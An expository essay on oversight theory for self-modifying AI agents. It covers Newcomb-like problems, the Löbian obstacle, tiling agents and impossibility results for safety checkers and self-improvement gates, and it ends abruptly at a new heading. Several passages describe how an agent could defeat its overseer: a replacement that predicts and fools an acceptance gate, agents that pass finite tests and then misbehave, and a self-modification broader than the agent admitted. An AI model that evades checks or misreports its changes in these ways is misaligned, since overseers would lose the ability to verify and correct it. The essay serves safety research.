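# Can bounded human overseers supervise agents that reason about their own decision procedures?

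## What is being supervised, and what an overseer can look at

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and its overseer is the person or group that approves, scores, corrects or stops it. In most engineering, the overseer is more capable than the agent. Someone testing a thermostat, for example, knows what temperature the room should be and can work out what the device will do at any reading. Oversight gets harder when the agent has more time, computing power or knowledge than the people watching it. It gets harder still when the agent can examine how it makes decisions, conclude that another way would work better, and change itself accordingly.

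A decision procedure is the process an agent actually uses to turn beliefs and goals into a choice. A decision theory is a general rule for which choice is rational given those beliefs and goals, and an agent's procedure may or may not follow one. Philosophers developed rival decision theories mostly with humans in mind, but the differences matter for software because people can read, copy and edit a program's decision procedure. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that situations where the theories disagree are easy to set up for agents whose source code can be copied.

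### How an overseer can be the weaker party

A bounded overseer has less computing time, less knowledge, or fewer axioms than the agent it supervises.

Take computing time first. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a box with an absurdly elaborate machine inside. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine the box contains and still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. An overseer who holds the agent's complete source code can be in just this position. Nobody has concealed anything, and the overseer still cannot say what the agent will do. (Vinge's principle, that no one can predict in detail the actions of a smarter agent, is the general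 form of the difficulty.)

More computing does not fix a shortage of knowledge. Oesterheld's paper models an overseer that scores each action after the agent has taken it. So that the scores set the right incentives, he assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Without that assumption, the score measures how good the action looks given what the overseer knows. For example, a doctor's unusual prescription looks like a mistake to someone who has not seen the blood test. The remedy is to give the overseer the missing fact, along with some reason to believe it if only the agent reports it.

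Axioms are the assumptions from which a formal proof starts, and two reasoners may accept different ones. An overseer with the weaker set can check the agent's proof line by line, find no mistake, and still have no reason to believe the conclusion. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this gap hard to close because, roughly, no consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. As Soares and Fallenstein note, an agent that relies on formal logic therefore has trouble verifying even an agent that reasons much as it does. An overseer with weaker axioms than the agent's is in a worse position. It would have to adopt a new assumption that it cannot prove, and neither more time nor more facts about the world would change that.

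### What it means to reason about one's own decisions

The agents at issue have three abilities. They can predict their own choices, compare their decision procedure with alternatives, and rewrite it.

Self-prediction interferes with choosing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If the agent compares options by conditional probability, it has to divide by the probability that it takes each one. If it is already certain that it will not take the ten, that probability is zero and the calculation for the ten is undefined.

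An agent that decides by proof does no better. Suppose it searches for a proof of what taking each bill would bring, takes the five if a proof ranks the five higher, and otherwise takes the ten. If it finds a proof that taking the five brings $5 and taking the ten brings nothing, it takes the five. The claim "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is then true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and logic counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, this agent does find such a proof and takes the five, so further reflection does not prevent the mistake.

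An agent with the second ability can treat the choice of a decision procedure as one more decision. It can estimate how well it would do under different procedures in the situations it expects to meet. If it finds a better one, it needs the third ability to adopt it.

Self-modification is an agent's change to its own program, goals or decision procedure. The agent that results is called a successor, as is any new agent the original builds. An ordinary policy takes the history *h* of everything the agent has seen and done and returns an action. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines a self-modifying agent as a policy π that returns a pair, π(*h*) = ⟨*a*′, π′⟩, where *a*′ is the next action and π′ is the policy that chooses from then on. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses nearly the same definition, but the agent picks the next policy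 from a set of named policies.

Both works need to assume that what the agent perceives may depend on its outward actions but not on its changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also makes this assumption, and states it explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for a program running unobserved, but it fails once somebody else reads the code and acts on what they find, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in decision theory.

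### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. In his version, you have enormous confidence in a being's power to predict your choices. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, instead use a predictor that is right 90% of the time, which gives the arithmetic a definite probability.

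An agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined the agent and forecast its choice, and it put the million in the closed box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this. It has ample time to think after the predictor has finished, and nothing it does now can change what the closed box contains.

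| | Predictor forecast "closed box only" | Predictor forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

"Right 90% of the time" has to mean that the predictor correctly forecasts 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. An overall success rate of 90% is not enough, because if nine in ten people took both boxes, a predictor with no skill could reach that rate by forecasting "both" for everybody, which would leave every closed box empty.

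An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats its act as evidence about the outcome. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act, and chooses the act with the highest expected value. If it takes one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.9, which gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If it takes both, the closed box is full with probability 0.1, which gives 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So it takes one box. With these prizes, it would do the same for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

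An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Its choice cannot affect the contents of the closed box, so it uses the same probability *p* that the box is full for both acts. Taking only the closed box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the agent takes both. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, leaving the $1,000 is auspicious but not efficacious, because it is evidence that the closed box contains the million but does not cause it to.

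An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the whole policy that looks best from a prior, a set of probabilities fixed before any observation, and carries it out. Wei Dai proposed the idea in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes a decision as a program choosing the output of its own source code. That choice affects every other computation whose result depends on the output. The predictor's forecast is one such computation, at least to the extent that it tracks the program. The policy of leaving the $1,000 is then worth $900,000, and the policy of taking it is worth $101,000. An EDT agent also leaves the $1,000 here, but if the closed box is transparent and the agent sees the million, it takes both boxes because it is now sure of the million. The UDT agent still leaves the $1,000, since under a policy of taking it the box would most likely have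 been empty. UDT is less finished than the other two theories. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of the logical dependence it relies on.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on which choice is rational. He argues for taking both boxes if the predictor is only moderately accurate, since it could be relying on statistical patterns in people. A near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The chooser could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation, whose choice does cause the box to be filled, so even CDT favours taking one box. Schmidtz and Wright argue that the chooser should take both boxes if it is certain that its choice has no influence on the contents, and one box if it cannot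 rule influence out. On either account, an agent and its overseer could both reason correctly about the same two boxes and still disagree because they know different things about the predictor.

A software agent can face a Newcomb-like problem in fairly ordinary circumstances. In such a problem, something already settled depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or is correlated with that choice. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The predictor may be the overseer. Language models can at least discuss Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI reports on DTBench, a question set from the AI safety group Redwood Research. It has 537 questions about these problems, 130 of which probe attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. A model's recommendations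 on a questionnaire may differ from how it chooses.

### A request for approval

Suppose an agent that follows CDT learns on Monday that it will face the two boxes on Wednesday. On Tuesday the predictor will read the agent's code and fill the closed box or leave it empty. So on Monday the agent asks its overseer to approve a code change that will make it leave the visible $1,000 behind.

If the overseer refuses the change, the agent will take both boxes and can expect $101,000. If the overseer approves it, the agent can expect $900,000. All three theories, including CDT, favour the change on Monday because the new code will cause a different forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, accepted by some causal decision theorists, that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational even though taking one box is not. The overseer can therefore approve the change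 without first deciding which theory is right.

On Wednesday, the agent leaves behind $1,000 that it could have taken for free. An inspector who sees only this will see a fault. In one run out of ten the record looks worse, because the predictor has erred, the closed box is empty and the agent leaves with no money. But the inspector cannot safely correct the apparent fault. If the overseer's staff regularly step in on Wednesday to collect the $1,000, a predictor that foresees this on Tuesday will leave the closed box empty. Approving the change is worth $799,000 only if the overseer then lets the agent carry it out.

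An overseer would be mistaken to take this as a reason to tolerate strange behaviour. An agent with a bug that made it ignore cash would act identically on Wednesday. So would an agent whose change was broader than it had admitted, and which would now give up money, or anything else in its care, whenever it believed someone had predicted it. The overseer has to look at something besides the act to tell these agents apart.

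### Four things an overseer could check

- The action. The overseer scores what the agent does, here the leaving of the $1,000. Lack of knowledge is the main danger, since an overseer who has never heard of the predictor will mark the act down by $1,000. Success means that the overseer ranks the available actions as it would if it knew everything relevant that the agent knows.
- The argument for the action. The agent explains on Monday why the change pays, perhaps with a proof. The overseer may lack the time to follow the argument, the facts to test its premises (is there a predictor, and is it right 90% of the time?) or the axioms to accept its conclusion. Success means that true claims can convince the overseer and false ones cannot, however skilfully the agent argues.
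- The decision procedure. The overseer examines the process that produces the choices, by reading the code or by some other route. Success means that the overseer can make correct general statements about how the agent will choose, including in situations that nobody has tested.
- The successor. The overseer asks what the agent will be after the change, and what that agent may go on to build. Success means that whatever made the old agent acceptable, above all its readiness to accept correction, still holds of the new one and of those that come after it.

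The clause about untested situations is needed because good behavior in tests can be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the board's seemingly relevant features would never have revealed this solution.

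Timing also limits what the overseer can use. On Monday there is no action to score, so the overseer has only the agent's argument, its current code and the proposed successor. By Wednesday the overseer can see the action, but a refusal can no longer change what the predictor put in the box.

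## The view that trust needs a theory of self-reference first

On Monday, the overseer in the two-box example had to rule on a successor that had not yet acted. Some researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that nobody can make such a ruling well without a theory of how an agent reasons reliably about itself and about agents like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares developed it, and Abram Demski still works on it. They argue that neither tests nor predictions can cover everything a smarter agent might do, so confidence in it has to come from knowing why its reasoning is reliable.

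### Why tests fall short

An agent that keeps improving itself may make thousands of changes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, argues that each change should not add a sizeable independent risk of catastrophe. Suppose an overseer's careful testing leaves each change with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 changes safely, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000.

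Risk doesn't accumulate in this way with proofs. If the axioms are true, every change that the agent proves safe is safe. If an axiom is false, many proofs may fail together, but further changes add little to that risk. Yudkowsky limits the argument to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. He also limits it to the early stages of self-improvement, when the changes happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to apply.

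Statistical methods can also cap the total risk, which weakens the argument somewhat. An overseer could keep the total risk within 2% by allowing a 1% chance of wrongly accepting the first change, 0.5% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that accepts an agent's modifications against a fixed error budget. But the system freezes the underlying model and lets the agent change only a small adapter and the software around the model, so its checks can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. It would not cover an agent that could rewrite its whole decision procedure.

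### Vinge's principle

Gaps in testing would matter less if the overseer could predict what the agent would do in untested situations. According to Vinge's principle, the overseer can't do this in detail for a smarter agent and has to judge it in general terms instead. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the subject, explains that anyone who could predict the smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart as that agent.

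Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would make. If they had been able to work those out in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how the program searched through possible continuations of a game, so they could justifiably conclude that it was trying to win and was good at it.

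Deep Blue's programmers held a belief about every move it might make, without naming any particular move. Arbital turns this into a rule for formal work: an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every action" or "there is an action". The rule allows "Whatever the successor does, it will first have checked that the act is safe" but not "The successor will move its bishop", because that names a particular action.

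The usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, breaks this rule. To evaluate an action, the agent must know what it will do afterwards, so it plans its response to every later contingency before its first choice. MIRI's researchers turned to agents that reason by formal proof because a proof can establish a general claim about actions that nobody has listed. They doubted that real agents would act on proofs alone, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

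Deep Blue's programmers had an advantage over the overseer of a self-modifying agent because Deep Blue did not design its own replacement. If it had, the programmers would have needed to know that it would evaluate the replacement as soundly as they had evaluated Deep Blue.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a cautious agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component suggests a different action and supplies a proof that this action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The proof is in some formal theory *T*, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. Anyone who believes that *T*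 proves only true things can conclude that the agent will do at least as well, in expectation, as it would by always taking the default.

Now the component suggests that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design, which also uses *T*. The agent can try to justify the change as its designers justified building it:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will either take its default action or take an action that *T* proves to be at least as good.
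2. If the successor takes its default, there is no problem, provided that the new default is no worse than the old one.
3. If the successor takes another action, the agent knows that *T* proves the action to be at least as good as the default. It still has to conclude that the action really is at least as good.
4. The agent cannot inspect the successor's proof, because the successor has not found it yet. So the agent needs a general principle, that whatever *T* proves about such actions is true. Since the agent acts only on proofs in *T*, it has to prove this principle in *T*.

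The agent needs its proof system *T* to prove that *T* is sound, at least for claims about which actions are good enough. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, for any claim φ, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only when *T* already proves φ.

The proof, outlined here and set out line by line in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that *T* proves "if □φ, then φ". Like any theory that can express ordinary arithmetic, *T* can also express a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ".

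- If *T* proves ψ, it also proves "if □ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent. *T* can verify its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well. Together these give a proof of φ.
- *T* can carry out the reasoning in the previous step itself, so it proves "if □ψ, then □φ".
- By assumption *T* proves "if □φ, then φ". Chaining the two gives "if □ψ, then φ".
- But that is equivalent to ψ. So *T* has proved ψ, can verify that it has done so, and therefore proves φ.

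Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is the false claim that 0 = 1, because "if □φ, then φ" is then equivalent to the claim that *T* is consistent.

The cautious agent wants to trust *T* on every claim of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", including claims about terrible actions. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proved its own soundness for all these claims, it would also prove the claims themselves, and the agent would have a valid proof in favour of any action. If *T* does not prove its own soundness, the agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even when the change is obviously harmless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

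Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on as it is. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the machine could "prove" that any policy is an improvement, and it might happen to adopt the best one. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any change is strictly better than carrying on.

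An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, add to the one before it the assumption that whatever that earlier theory proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even if it is more capable in other respects. After seven rewrites the agent has only ZFC and cannot justify another change in this way.

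### An overseer with stronger axioms

The same reasoning applies when a human overseer does the trusting. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that builds an assistant, which uses the same axioms, to prove theorems for it. The machine is allowed to take an action once it has established a certain sentence, and the assistant reports that it has proved that sentence. The machine now knows that the sentence is provable but cannot conclude that it is true, so it has to check every line of the proof, even though it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

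An overseer who accepts only the agent's axioms must, like the machine, work through the agent's entire proof before relying on the result, even if the proof runs to a billion lines. If the overseer also accepts that whatever those axioms prove is true, good evidence that a proof exists is enough. Weaver describes cases in which a proof would be astronomically long, but a short argument shows that it could be constructed. In such cases, even an overseer with limited computing power can follow the short argument and accept the result.

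People are often willing to make the extra assumption. The designers of the cautious agent had no reason to switch it on unless they already believed that *T* was sound, and logicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent. But if the assumption is wrong, the overseer will certify false conclusions as readily as true ones. The certificate also covers only what was proved. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the proofs are about expected utility as defined by a given model of the world, so a valid proof can still support a disastrous action if the model is bad.

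The overseer also can't solve this by sharing its extra assumption with the agent. The agent could then approve one more generation of successors, but it would have the same axioms as the overseer. The overseer would need an even stronger assumption to certify the agent's new proofs without reading them.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can go wrong if, despite logicians' objections, it assumes that its own future reasoning is sound. Fallenstein and Soares show how with an agent whose only goal is to get a certain button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code.

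The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a sound argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be met in both cases, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button, even though each future self it trusts reasons at least as well as it does.

An agent that uses ZFC does not put off pressing the button forever, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its future self's argument would be sound. It cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Any repair to the obstacle therefore has to give the agent some trust in its successors without letting it put things off forever.

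Overseers can make the same mistake. If the overseer approves a change because it assumes the agent has checked it, and the agent proposes the change because it assumes the overseer will catch any errors, nobody has checked it. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, proposed a suitable standard, which requires every decision to have actually been verified by some particular version of the agent.

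### Attempts to repair the logic

The most obvious repair is an endless series of theories, each proving the next sound, so that the agent never runs out of logical strength. However, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in such a series proves the full soundness of the next, none of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Such a theory could prove that the agent presses the button at some step even though the agent does not press it at step 1, step 2 or any other step reachable by counting.

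Fallenstein found an endless series of theories that does work, because each theory trusts the next only on claims of a limited kind. These are claims that something checkable holds at every time, such as "up to time *t*, the agent has not destroyed the world", for every *t*. All the theories in the series are sound, and an agent that uses them can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. "The agent will eventually press the button" is not a claim of this kind, because it sets no deadline, so no check at any particular time could refute it. The series therefore lets an agent trust its successors to avoid a harm forever, but not to complete a task that has no deadline. Fallenstein and Soares show that the series can also handle goals in which later rewards count for less according to a fixed, computable schedule, which gives the agent a reason not to delay.

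Parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, does without the visible step down to weaker axioms. Roughly, the agent reasons with a number *n* whose value it leaves open. In the version Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar programmed in 2015, *n* counts certain very large sets that the axioms assume to exist. If *n* of those sets are enough to prove a claim, the system can conclude that the claim is true as long as *n* + 1 of them exist. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. But the agent trusts an exact copy of itself only about future decisions, so if it watches a copy work through the decision it now faces, it cannot save time by adopting the copy's answer.

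Weaver's repair changes what counts as permission to act. The simplest version lets the agent act on "*A* is provable" as well as on the sentence *A* itself, which solves the problem of the assistant's report. It fails when the agent can prove only that "either *A* is true or *A* is provable". Either possibility ought to justify acting on *A*, but the agent can't tell which one holds. Weaver therefore lets the agent act when *A* is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for it. His rules let the agent infer "*A* is assertible" from *A* but not the reverse, because the reverse inference would bring in the contradiction. His system also proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so *A* is assertible whether it is true or provable, and the agent can act in the "either" case. Weaver shows that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never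 proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

The workshop summary tested a related rule, which it credits to Weaver, under which the agent ignores any number of "it is provable that" prefixes when it decides what to do. The rule helps an agent that wrote a theorem in a notebook and returns a week later, having forgotten the proof. The agent can conclude from the note only that the theorem is provable, but the rule lets it act on that. However, the summary concludes that the rule does not remove the original obstacle. The rule also does not let the agent rely on a copy's decision, because the agent can tell that the copy had a proof with some number of prefixes but cannot prove what the number was.

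Ahrenbach argues that the problem extends well beyond proof-based machines. Löb's theorem follows in any logic of knowledge or belief that meets four conditions: the reasoner can form self-referential sentences, it knows the consequences of what it knows, it knows every theorem of the logic, and it knows that it knows what it knows. The most widely used logics of knowledge meet the last three and also assume that whatever a reasoner knows is true. Adding self-referential sentences to these logics makes the reasoner "know" every sentence, including false ones. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid this. A consistent account of a self-reflecting reasoner is therefore possible, but an overseer would still need another way to find out whether a particular agent fits it.

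### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

People make plans that depend on their future selves without first proving that their future reasoning will be sound. They rely on how dependable they have been in the past. If people can do this, an artificial agent presumably can too, and then the Löbian obstacle is a problem only for an unusual kind of machine that nobody has to build.

Yudkowsky conceded from the start that his model was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared the research to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is not enough to build Deep Blue, but someone who could not describe even the unlimited player would be too confused to build a limited one. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* objected that there might be billions of equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, including a chess program that adjusts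 its own scoring of positions, and that a result about one of them would probably have no bearing on the system people eventually built. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it leaves out.

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's work while it was considering a grant. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include three reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's program. The external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and believed that no earlier system had supported towers of self-reasoning of any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the program on any self-updating software, and it did not seem to include a working proof checker inside the logic.

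The two internal reviewers doubted that the problem was worth solving. One thought it would probably not arise for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. The other expected future agents to rely mostly on rules of thumb, and suggested easier solutions for any that did reason by proof. Designers could give such an agent enough extra axioms for any finite number of generations, or let it improve separate modules as long as each module kept certain simple properties.

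Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this. He agreed that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably not face the same difficulty, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, an observation MIRI wanted to turn into a theory. He was less persuaded by the appeal to rules of thumb, arguing that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation will probably fail too. MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it did not help. A large finite supply of axioms would work in a sense, but would not explain what was wrong with existing models of self-reflection.

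After these concessions, the case for the research depends on whether people can make very capable AI safe without understanding in principle how it reasons, and no longer on whether the Löbian obstacle would stop a real system. Soares thought that this would be very hard, and also that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. He suspected that these two beliefs explained most of his disagreement with the reviewers. A better theorem about self-trust would not settle either belief.

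### From proof to probability

In a reply under Demski (2024), *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has since lost interest in the proof-based approach because results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Instead of having an agent prove that each of its actions is safe, he wants to prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties, that the agent will choose to keep them when it modifies itself, and that not too much goes wrong if the proof's assumptions are slightly false. A property that agents keep in this way is said to tile.

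Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties. Demski and his colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility, including agents based on several versions of updateless decision theory.

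Using probabilities does not resolve the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into the paradox in almost the same form. A discussion under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reaches the same conclusion about reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets probabilistic agents reason about agents like themselves. One participant suggests that the agent would probably act if it valued later results less. Demski objects that reflective oracles let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so they do not show how to trust someone whose actions one cannot predict.

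Demski sees the broader question behind all this work as "when can one intelligence trust another?" The two intelligences may be an AI and its successor, or a person and an AI. A theorem about a person and an AI would give conditions under which an overseer can justifiably rely on an agent it cannot predict. Demski also models corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down, as the reverse case, in which an AI has to decide whether to interfere with human decisions.

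He considers this perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, but says its results are far from offering any non-obvious advice. He can even imagine researchers solving the problem of trust between AI systems without learning much about when people should trust AI. The existing theory works best when the agent's values are completely specified. Human overseers are often unsure what they want and disagree with one another, and they may describe the world in terms the agent does not use. A theorem for them would have to show how an agent can serve an overseer who is still working out their own goals.

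## Impossibility theorems for checkers, and the claims a weak checker can still verify

An overseer who cannot justify trusting an agent's reasoning could check the agent's claims one at a time. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have found ways for a weak checker to verify claims made by a much stronger prover. But no checker can answer every question about every program, so the overseer has to choose which claims to ask the agent to prove.

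### Why no test works for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to other properties of programs. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on the program's behaviour (the outputs it gives for its inputs) and some programs have it while others lack it.

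Suppose somebody had a safety test that worked on every program. Assume that a program that runs forever without producing anything counts as safe, and pick any unsafe program *U*. To find out whether a program *M* stops on an input *w*, write a new program that runs *M* on *w*, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like *U*. If *M* never stops, the new program never produces anything, so it is safe. If *M* does stop, the new program behaves like *U*, so it is unsafe. The safety test would therefore reveal whether *M* stops, which no algorithm can do in general. (If a program that does nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of *U*.)

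Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. It also does not strictly apply to a real computer, which has finite memory, because someone could in principle examine every state it can reach. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a finite system can still have far too many states for any machine to check, as chess does with about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. A result for one finite machine also need not hold for the machine that a rewrite produces.

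### Whether safety survives a rewrite

In his June 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether an overseer who knows that an agent is safe now can tell whether it will be safe after its next self-modification. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor. Under a given rule, some programs stay safe or stay unsafe, while others switch from one to the other. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, then whether a program switches is also a property of its behaviour. Rice's theorem applies again, so no algorithm can decide which programs switch.

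He concludes that no algorithm can take an agent already known to be safe and predict whether its successor will be safe. This does not hold for every rule for producing successors, and it fails for his own illustration of the theorem. In that example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the rule produces a successor that never answers any input except 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, and an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can tell whether the original program in this example was safe.

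For some other rules, the forecast is impossible. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and the successor does on each input n what the original does on input n + 1. The successor is then safe only if the original returns 0 on input 1. Knowing what the original does on input 0 doesn't help, and determining what it does on input 1 can be as hard as the halting problem.

So how well an overseer can supervise an agent depends on which rewrites the overseer permits. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if the agent can choose only from a small, fixed set of rewrites, though the agent is then less able to improve.

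### Supervising the supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an overseer who uses a second AI to check the first starts an infinite regress. A supervisor weaker than the agent sees only part of what the agent does, and the agent can misbehave in the part the supervisor misses. A supervisor strong enough to see everything is itself a general agent that can modify itself, so something has to check that it will remain a good supervisor. That checker has the same problem, so the last supervisor is unchecked no matter how many are added.

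His case against weak supervisors assumes that they check an agent only by running it on a finite list of inputs. A program that behaves well on every listed input and badly on the next one will pass. If the agent extends its good behaviour each time the list grows, it will pass every round of testing and be unsafe throughout. But a checker can also read the program. For example, the code of a program that doubles whole numbers is enough to show that its output is always even. A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, and checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one.

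The argument about strong supervisors assumes that they modify themselves. A proof checker can stay unchanged, so people can examine it once and keep using it. They still have to trust its axioms, and the Löbian obstacle limits how far an agent can rely on the proofs of successors that share its axioms. But the regress of supervisors requires each checker to be another general intelligence, and a proof checker doesn't have to be one.

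### What a time limit restores

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, an October 2026 preprint, Moser, Frolov and colleagues consider an automatic gate that decides whether to accept a proposed replacement for an agent. The gate might be a set of tests or another AI model, but it must always reach a decision. An ideal gate would accept every improvement and reject everything else. No gate can guarantee this if there is no limit on how long programs can run.

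The proof constructs a replacement that runs the gate's code to predict whether the gate would accept it. The replacement then fails at its task if the gate would accept it and succeeds if the gate would reject it, so the gate's decision is wrong either way. In Newcomb's problem the overseer may predict the agent, whereas here the agent predicts its overseer.

Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help, because even then no gate can keep its chance of error to a third or less on every proposal. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the replacement it misjudges harder to find, but that replacement still exists, and an agent can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The proof requires the gate to be a program, so the theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, and whether a human would do better remains open.

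If the gate instead considers a fixed number of proposals and scores each program only on what it does within a fixed number of steps, it can run every proposal up to the step limit and accept one that scores higher than the current agent, if there is one. A replacement can no longer use the trick of predicting the gate, because running the gate takes more steps than the limit allows.

These guarantees apply to the time-limited score, which can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent solves 20 tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores 0. The first update makes it fast enough on one task but makes it fail another. Its score rises to 1, although it now solves only 19 tasks. After ten such updates, it scores 10 and solves only 10 tasks. The gate's verdicts about the score were all correct, and no agent was trying to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally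 re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### Refusing agents that come without a proof

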